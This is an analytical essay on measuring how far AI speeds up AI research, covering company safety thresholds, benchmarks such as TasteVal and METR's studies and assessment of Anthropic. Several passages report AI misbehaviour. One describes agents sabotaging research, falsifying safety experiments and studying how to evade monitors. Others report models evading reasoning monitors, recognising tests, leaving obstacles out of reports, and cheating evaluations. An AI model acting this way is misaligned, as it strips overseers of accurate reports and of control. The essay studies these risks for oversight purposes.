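Electricity is the main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, electric generators had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who only replaced steam with electric power gained little. The large gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Each industry had to learn how to do this by experiment.

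Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool, made by the company Epic to detect sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection.

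A popular tool may still do little of the economy's work. One study found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. These figures imply that AI made each assisted hour about 25 per cent more productive, so the total gain was small mostly because people used AI for so few of their working hours.

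These figures are now more than two years old, and some of the essay's evidence about AI's abilities is even more out of date. The essay describes agents as struggling with reliability, but agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The history of electricity is still good evidence that large organizations change slowly, though it is weaker evidence about a technology that can do some of the reorganizing itself.

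Bowman's drop-in worker would avoid many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They argue that much of an organization's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so AI cannot learn it from documents. A drop-in worker would learn it as new employees do, by asking colleagues and making small mistakes. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *My AI Opinions* (2026). A company that adopts computers has to hire technicians and security experts, but a sufficiently able AI could do that work itself and train the staff to use it. Alexander thinks regulation is the strongest reason to expect a long delay, because an AI cannot simply work around the law.

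Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that powerful technologies often have social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. For example, few people expected so many users to treat chatbots as companions. This is a good reason to watch effects closely, but it makes them harder to use in a definition. A developer deciding on safeguards needs to classify an AI before releasing it, when its unpredictable effects aren't yet known.

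### Danger before the statistics move

Because adoption is slow, AI could also enter and leave this class before the economy reflects it. Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time between its arrival and the point when AI actually does half of those jobs. His rough estimate is a 25 per cent chance that the gap is under 3 years and a 50 per cent chance that it is under 10. He also gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will take less than 4 years to go from AGI to being obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields.

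By Alexander's middle estimates, AI would outdo the greatest geniuses in most fields about six years before it did half of knowledge work. Analysts who waited for AI to do half of that work before calling it early dangerous AI would be describing systems that were no longer early. Alexander's numbers are personal guesses, and he regards the diffusion gap as very uncertain. But the conclusion depends only on the order of the two events, and a slower spread through the economy makes that order more likely.

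AI companies also face much weaker obstacles to adoption. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and protect patients before it lets AI make decisions. An AI company can give a new model to its own engineers the day training ends. Its staff already know how to use such tools, and most mistakes in research code waste only time and computing power. A misaligned AI could therefore be working on its successors long before most employers adopt it.

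Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes an extreme version of this, a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. People then suddenly face a superintelligence in a society much like today's. In another scenario, the "turbocharged economy", AI drives growth in many industries first. People learn by trial and error to manage AI agents of roughly human ability, and the intelligence explosion comes later. Economic statistics would give good warning of an intelligence explosion in the turbocharged economy, but almost none of a silent one.

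Forethought is not convinced that the silent path deserves most of the attention it gets. Existing AI already seems nearly able to transform parts of the economy, technologies rarely improve in huge jumps, and adoption can be quick once a product is good enough. The silent path may be popular partly because a world that has hardly changed is easier to imagine. These are good reasons to expect some economic warning but not to rely on it, since the warning could come from other companies' products while the most dangerous system was still in private use.

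Someone who expects slow adoption could reply that even an AI inside a company has to affect the outside world to cause a catastrophe, and that it would meet the same obstacles there as any other technology. Some obstacles would certainly slow it down. For example, an AI that needed robots would have to wait for factories. But regulators and cautious managers delay people who ask for permission, and a misaligned AI trying to steal computing power would not ask. Physical limits are therefore more reassuring than slow procedures.

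The share of work that AI *could* do is the most useful of the three shares for defining early dangerous AI, because a developer can estimate it before release. But the estimate should probably give extra weight to work that is relevant to the danger, such as AI research and computer security, even if few people do it. The share that AI actually does is better for judging how much people depend on AI, and so how hard it would be to switch off.

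### The limits of economic statistics

The share of work that AI does is hard to infer from national statistics, partly because productivity grows even without AI. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming has risen by an average of about 2.1 per cent a year since the late 1940s, so a similar rise today would not by itself be evidence that AI was contributing.

If AI makes an assisted hour 25 per cent more productive, as the 2024 study implied, its use would have to spread to another 8.4 per cent of all working hours every year to produce growth of 2.1 per cent by itself. If the gain per hour has grown since 2024, a smaller spread would be enough. If AI use spread much more slowly, its effect would be hard to distinguish from other changes in productivity.

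Employment figures are also hard to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their essay that copywriters, translators and a few other groups had seen substantial job losses. In many other occupations, AI modestly helped professionals with their existing work without replacing them.

An employer can hand some of its staff's work to AI without changing how many people it employs. Jobs can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession. A count of jobs also does not measure how much more of the work AI could have done.

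AI companies' sales are easier to count, but they need to be very large to show up in national figures. The United States produces more than $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so $100 billion in annual sales would equal only about a third of 1 per cent of its output. Even that would exaggerate AI's share, because some of the sales are to customers abroad and much of the money goes on chips and electricity, which statisticians count as the output of other industries. An AI that a company keeps for its own research brings in no sales.

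## The thresholds AI companies set for automated AI research

When a company uses an AI only for its own research, outsiders learn how capable it is mainly from the company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a policy covering such systems that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has said it will require stronger safeguards. All three policies include thresholds for AI that automates or speeds up AI R&D.

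Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but in November it was still using the framework's High and Critical levels to classify its models.

| Threshold | What the company asks | Baseline | Cost limit |
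|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first test | Could AI replace all our research scientists and research engineers? | Its own staff | Five times the cost of the staff |
| Anthropic, second test | Has AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automated research? | The rate it would otherwise expect, and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI | None |
| OpenAI, High | Does AI help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant? | 2024 | None |
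| OpenAI, Critical | Is AI a superhuman research scientist, or does it let us produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time? | 2024 | None |
| Google, acceleration | Has our use of AI made AI progress substantially faster? | "Historical rates" | None |
| Google, automation | Could AI do all the work of any Google team that improves AI? | Its own teams | Roughly the same total cost |

### Doubling progress and replacing a team

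Anthropic's doubling test is harder to meet than it sounds, because yearly gains in AI multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled in speed only if a single year brings that much.

Doubling overall progress would also require researchers to get more than twice as much done. By Greenblatt's formula, employees would have to work 3.5 times faster if compute were not a bottleneck, and about 5 times faster if the bottleneck removed 39 per cent of the gain. Under the square-root rule, they would have to work about 12 times faster.

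The doubling counts only if AI is plausibly responsible for much of it, so a company that just hired more people or bought more chips would not meet the test. The trend also has to look likely to lead to even faster progress. Both conditions prevent false alarms, but somebody has to judge what caused the speed-up. Setting the baseline takes judgement too. Anthropic uses the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models built without significant help from AI. Since AI now writes much of the company's code, recent generations probably don't qualify, and the baseline will get more dated every year.

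OpenAI's example of a model generation is the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3. To meet this test for Critical, OpenAI would have to complete such a step in a fifth of the time, about four weeks, and keep up that pace for several months. If it waited three months to confirm the pace, it would by then have made as much progress as used to take 15 months. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a lagging indicator, and its other test for Critical, a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning. Anthropic reduces the delay by counting a doubling that it expects as well as one it has already seen.

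Whether an AI reaches Google's automation level depends on what "any team" means. An AI that could replace the team that maintains Google's testing software, but not the team that invents new training methods, would qualify if "any" means "at least one" but not if it means "every". The second reading seems more likely, because Google warns that somebody with an AI at this level and enough computing power might soon build something far more capable. An AI that could only maintain testing software would not create that risk.

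### What a company has to do after crossing a threshold

In February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

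The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. For AI that crosses the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects and keep logs of all critical AI development work. AI systems would search these logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AIs. The company also plans to systematically test the behaviour of its model, Claude, and to publish reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

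Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal the AI to cause a catastrophe, not even the company's own chief executive or a team backed by a powerful state. It should also argue that the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. By then, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind these arguments, so the developer should consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

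Anthropic commits to this standard only in some circumstances. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it has made the argument or lost its lead. It has also made commitments for cases where it is confident that other developers are taking similar care.

At the High threshold, OpenAI has to reduce the associated risks sufficiently before it releases the model. For self-improvement, this mainly means protecting the model from theft. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It has said it will halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

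If a model reaches either of Google's levels, an internal body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. The developers must provide a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Google does not require this review before developing the model further.

Google also recommends security levels based on a scale from the research organization RAND. At level 3, which it recommends for the acceleration threshold, a developer might ensure that no employee can access the model's weights alone. At level 4, which it recommends for the automation threshold, the developer might also isolate the weights. But Google can accept less security if, for example, it matches what other companies apply to similar models, so a competitor's weak security could lower the standard Google has to meet.

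### The danger of sabotage and the danger of speed

Company thresholds often combine two dangers that *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) treats separately. One comes from handing research over to AI, even if the research goes no faster, and the other comes from rapid progress.

If AI agents do most of a company's research, people see less of how the company builds and tests its models. Misaligned agents could put dangerous goals into training data, falsify safety experiments, or fail to report bad behaviour by another AI. They could also set up an "unauthorized internal deployment", using the company's chips for purposes it doesn't know about. For example, agents assigned to run experiments might instead study how to get past the company's monitors.

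Rapid progress is dangerous even if every agent is honest. Governments might not learn about a new ability in time to prepare for it, and developers might not have time to test new safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this adaptation lag. They also worry about proliferation, because an AI that could improve itself would become more dangerous after someone stole it or it escaped.

A company can face the danger of sabotage by AI agents without the danger of faster AI progress, and vice versa. For example, if a lack of chips limits research, agents could write nearly all of a company's code and have many opportunities to sabotage it, while progress barely speeds up. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose a separate threshold for each danger.

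A company crosses the first threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its research productivity more than losing half its engineers and researchers. If output grows with the square root of staff numbers, as the AI Futures Project assumes for coders, losing half the staff would reduce output by 29 per cent. The company would then cross the threshold once AI made its staff about 1.4 times as productive, well before it had a 3x AI.

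The second threshold is much higher. AI agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, helped by only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Catastrophic here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents could use up to 100 times the computing power leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues call the routes to such rapid improvement speculative and say AI may never cross this threshold.

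Each danger also needs different safeguards. They recommend that developers guard against sabotage by understanding the important details of how their models are trained and tested, and by being able to detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power. They recommend guarding against the dangers of speed by telling governments promptly about new risks and having security that can stop very well-funded thieves. They thought most of these measures would take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started when the paper appeared in April 2025 would not be ready until after April 2027.

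The first threshold is more relevant to early dangerous AI, because an AI can sabotage research without transforming its pace. Anthropic and Google both have separate thresholds for this danger, which are closer to the idea of "dangerous by default" than their thresholds for automated research.

Anthropic's threshold covers AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive systems and a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. It applies if such an AI could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where an AI could influence how its successors are trained and whether people think they are safe. The threshold depends on an AI's position as well as its ability, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access.

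Google's equivalent covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out their "significantly undermining human control". This is similar to Carlsmith's idea of vulnerability. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* had separate critical levels for misalignment. In April 2026, Google merged misalignment with AI research and made this a "tracked" level, a new category for significant risks that arise before the critical levels. A model that reaches it must undergo regular risk assessments, which also cover high-risk internal uses.

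### What the companies have concluded about their models

Before Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it had two thresholds for AI R&D. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one was the ability to compress two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year.

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. For this reason, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 the same day.

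In November, OpenAI concluded that a more recent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had crossed High, its lower threshold for self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, placed Astra at High and Sol below it. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High classification in this category, so its September predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had not been classed as High.

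The High threshold is fairly low. Giving every researcher an assistant roughly doubles the workforce, which under the square-root rule is like making the original staff 1.4 times faster, so the rating does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra is a 3x AI. The system card has a section on tests for High self-improvement but none on tests for Critical self-improvement, although it has separate sections on tests for both levels for biological weapons.

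The card also reports results that bear on the danger of sabotage. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. When reporting on their work, both new models were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High instead of dodging the question, but doubts that the company's extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most". He accepts that, for now, monitors can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see both the model's reasoning and its actions.

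OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. Such a researcher could be close to the Critical threshold, depending on how much better than people it was.

A company can also judge from its own experience whether a model has reached these thresholds. Google reasons that outsiders might try harder than its testers to get dangerous help with weapons from a model, but are unlikely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research. So if a model doesn't make Google's researchers much faster, it probably won't make anyone else much faster. Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code AI agents write by themselves, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. Staff may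 misjudge how much time a tool saves them, so their reports are more useful alongside tests.

### Moving thresholds and private judgements

Critics often say that companies change their thresholds when their models get close to them, and Anthropic's timing invites this suspicion. Two weeks after saying it was hard to rule out that a model had reached the entry-level threshold, Anthropic published a new policy without that threshold. Its lowest threshold for automated research is now the ability to replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or a doubling of AI progress.

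Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite drew on more than two years of using the policy and would keep what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain the risks from misaligned models and what it had done about them. It now publishes reports every three to six months that cover these risks for all its public models, whether or not they have crossed a threshold. Outsiders get more information than before, but they have lost a threshold that Anthropic had set in advance.

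In April, Anthropic also said that a doubling meant a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. It called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but the difference is large for anyone who had assumed it meant productivity.

OpenAI rewrote its safety rules after a problem with hacking, not with automated research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. That is a sacrifice for a company short of chips, and some evidence that OpenAI was not simply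 relaxing its rules. In November, the company released both GPT-6.2 models after rating them Critical for cybersecurity, so a Critical rating does not by itself prevent a release.

Another criticism is that the companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organizations tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5, for biological and cybersecurity risks, but not for self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should make these decisions, because the companies have a strong commercial interest in continuing development. It also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a "superhuman" research scientist. AI already outperforms people at many narrow research tasks, so OpenAI needs to explain what else a system must do to qualify.

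OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The institute also tested how easily people could monitor the model. These tests help show whether a model might sabotage research, but they don't measure how much it speeds research up.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that Google still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. Anthropic's policy goes furthest in requiring outside review. If a model crosses the automated R&D threshold and the public report on it leaves out important information, at least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see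 a fuller version and publish an assessment. But Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

The thresholds may also be too high to detect early dangerous AI. By Greenblatt's estimates, a 3x AI would reach neither Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speed-up nor OpenAI's of a fivefold one, and a 10x AI would reach only Anthropic's. Under the square-root rule, even a 10x AI would narrowly miss Anthropic's. An AI as able as a company's own engineers might therefore do much of that company's research without crossing either company's highest threshold.

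Anthropic accepts that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements, and its separate sabotage threshold already covers some of the gap. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before models reach its critical levels. Its acceleration level might also apply to a 3x AI, since the 1.6-fold speed-up Greenblatt expects from such a system could well count as "substantial". OpenAI has no level between High and Critical, so a model could go from speeding up OpenAI's staff 1.4-fold to speeding them up tenfold and still be rated High.

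## How the AI systems of late 2026 compare with the definitions

By late 2026, outside researchers had enough evidence to place the best AI systems roughly on Greenblatt's scale. At Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks investigating, AI probably speeds up AI R&D labour by two to eight times. That range includes a 3x AI but not a 10x AI. Nobody has shown that any system beats top experts at virtually all remote work, so there is no good reason to call one TEDAI. The evidence on danger is thinner because most studies measure how much AI helps people, not what it could do without safeguards.

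### A test of research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste separately from coding. Its eight open-ended AI research tasks covered subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. In each task, a "Researcher" described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the results. Each attempt could use the chip for up to 40 hours.

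The Researcher was sometimes an AI and sometimes one of 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid the experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help in designing experiments, and their best attempt became the standard for the AI systems to beat.

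If the best expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and an AI needs 20, the AI has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 came first among the 20 models in the study, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 might be only slightly more efficient than the best human attempt. It was also cheaper, at an average of $282 per attempt against $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

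AI agents did much worse at long research tasks only two years earlier. In late 2024, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) compared them with 61 experts on seven research engineering tasks. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. In TasteVal, newer models made better use of a long budget. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 chip-hours in 43 per cent of attempts, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5.

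The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which means they are reaching good answers much sooner. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing power used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' solutions for new ideas, and it found no component that wasn't already in the research literature. The experts' solutions had no new components either, so this is not evidence that people were more inventive. The strongest experts were clearly better at telling real improvements from chance. They began by measuring how much their results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

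TasteVal probably overstates AI ability because its tasks are easy to score. The Researcher gets a quick, reliable measure of progress after each experiment, which people working on real problems often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and no expert tried the harder version, so human performance might have fallen just as much.

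### Why 2.3 times the efficiency is not a 2.3-fold labour acceleration

Labour acceleration compares an AI with faster employees, who would choose the same experiments as before, but sooner. TasteVal measures whether an AI chooses better experiments, so a high multiplier is more like having extra chips than extra staff.

How much labour acceleration this is equivalent to depends on the compute bottleneck. Under the square-root rule, 2.3 times the computing power would make software research about 1.5 times as fast (√2.3 ≈ 1.5), and so would staff working 2.3 times as fast. If labour can't replace chips at all, no increase in the staff's speed would match the gain. If the company already has more chips than it can use, a very small increase would match it. A multiplier of 2.3 is therefore compatible with nearly any labour acceleration.

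TasteVal's comparison is also narrower than Greenblatt's. Greenblatt compares AI with staff who have only the tools of January 2023, while TasteVal gives everyone the same AI coder and so excludes any gains a company gets from automated coding. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on.

Anthropic has tested something closer to that choice with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the AI has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77 per cent of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. AI may therefore be well behind people at choosing research problems, although the proposals researchers prefer are not necessarily the best ones.

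TasteVal bears on whether AI progress could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues had found that research productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, short of the 15 per cent required, but they left out research taste. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier doubled every 4.6 points, or about 15 per cent a point (ln 2 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.15). That rate applies to the part of the research budget that pays for experiments.

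Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that this would push progress past the threshold under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, but only if AI directed every experiment and the company spent nothing on human researchers, whereas Anthropic still employs many. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more optimistic half of those assumptions, and under none of them if experiments took more than about 30 per cent of the budget. They call these results naive extrapolations.

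### Trials with programmers

A more direct way to measure labour acceleration is to give people work and see whether they finish it sooner with AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, though the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them about a fifth of their time.

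The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is mostly of historical interest. But the developers misjudged their own speed, and that is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The new recruits took 4 per cent less time. Both results are consistent with no effect, since both 95 per cent intervals extend to tasks taking 9 per cent longer.

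METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers would no longer take part in a study that might forbid them to use AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it, so the trial was missing the tasks on which AI helped most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once while doing other work, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR is now changing the study's design.

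Even an accurate measurement of time saved can overstate how much more valuable AI makes someone's work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The workers reported that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These figures could both be right. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data in ten minutes. It would have taken her a day without AI, but she would not have spent a day on it.

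But some of this extra work is important. An employee of a leading AI company told a workshop in 2025 that he had used AI to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Counting the time he would have needed to make them by hand exaggerates the benefit, but a measure limited to employees' usual work might leave them out.

Surveys of a company's own staff have further problems. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February, it objected to the company's use of a staff survey, citing the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions.

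### Tests that AI has outgrown

METR also assessed, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, whether the model or its near successors might cause a catastrophic loss of control. The evaluation cites Greenblatt's levels. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewed GPT-5's reasoning for signs that GPT-5 was doing badly on purpose. This matters because Greenblatt's definitions count what an AI could do if it tried. The review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not holding back, but it also found many instances of cheating. Later that year, METR (2025) did a similar evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

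These evaluations relied heavily on time horizon, and by 2026 METR was running out of long enough tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it could complete tasks that take a person that long about half the time. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so the 95 per cent interval was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June, METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in the tests.

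The human times are uncertain too. Some tasks have only a few successful human attempts, and for others METR had to estimate how long a person would take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculation with this uncertainty included. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 16 hours could really be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

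Greenblatt guessed that a 10x AI could handle tasks of about two working days (16 hours). By that measure, Mythos Preview had already reached that level in spring 2026. Estimates of its actual effect on research were lower, which suggests that Greenblatt was right to be unsure about task lengths. METR's latest results are consistent with its earlier ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that public models were becoming harder to measure.

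### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on a much closer look at a single company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, training runs, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

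The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the all-developer figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

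METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the cause is not faster growth in training compute.

Greenblatt's formula converts these figures into rough estimates of labour acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress 1.72 times as fast. Software progress must then be 2.8 times as fast, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.72. The table shows how fast the staff would have to work to achieve this under different assumptions about the compute bottleneck.

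| METR's estimate of overall speed-up | Part due to AI | Labour acceleration with no bottleneck | With a 39% loss | Under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 1.08 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 2.8 times | 4.0 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 (highest) | 2.52 | 4.8 times | 7.2 times | 23 times |

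On the main estimate, Anthropic's AI is close to a 3x AI if the bottleneck is weak, and approaching a 10x AI if it is strong. These figures may be slightly low, because AI was already helping with research in 2024 and 2025, while Greenblatt's baseline allows only the tools of January 2023. But they may also be too high, because Anthropic may spend more on running AI than Greenblatt's definition permits.

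Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates a higher figure of perhaps tenfold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She estimates that software progress must be two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, then squares this to get a labour acceleration of four to nine times. She adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more each month to keep up the new pace. Its present contribution must therefore be larger than the one that first doubled the speed of progress.

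Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. This is close to the tenfold estimate, but the agreement is only somewhat reassuring because programmers judged their own speed so badly in 2025. Cotra says the speed-up could plausibly be substantially more or less than tenfold.

METR's Thomas Kwa had tried another approach in July, starting from the amount of code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not mean eight times as much research. But Kwa (2026) found that standard economic models all implied more than a twofold speed-up if each line of code was as good and as concise as before, which is a large assumption when AI wrote most of the code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the modelling,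 and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

The estimates are for one company, Anthropic, which redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative for the largest estimate, saying it might help other AI developers go faster. Outsiders can see that Anthropic's scores are rising more quickly, but not METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. They also can't fully reproduce the trend, because it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He also says that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

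The secrecy also affects what the public hears about company thresholds. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that it had already passed that point. METR read both versions and agreed that Anthropic might have passed it.

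In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. This is about the closest thing to outside evidence on whether such models are dangerous by default, but it doesn't settle the question, because METR was judging the risk from automated research in the circumstances of the time, not what the models could do without safeguards.

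### Better measurements, and why experts may still disagree

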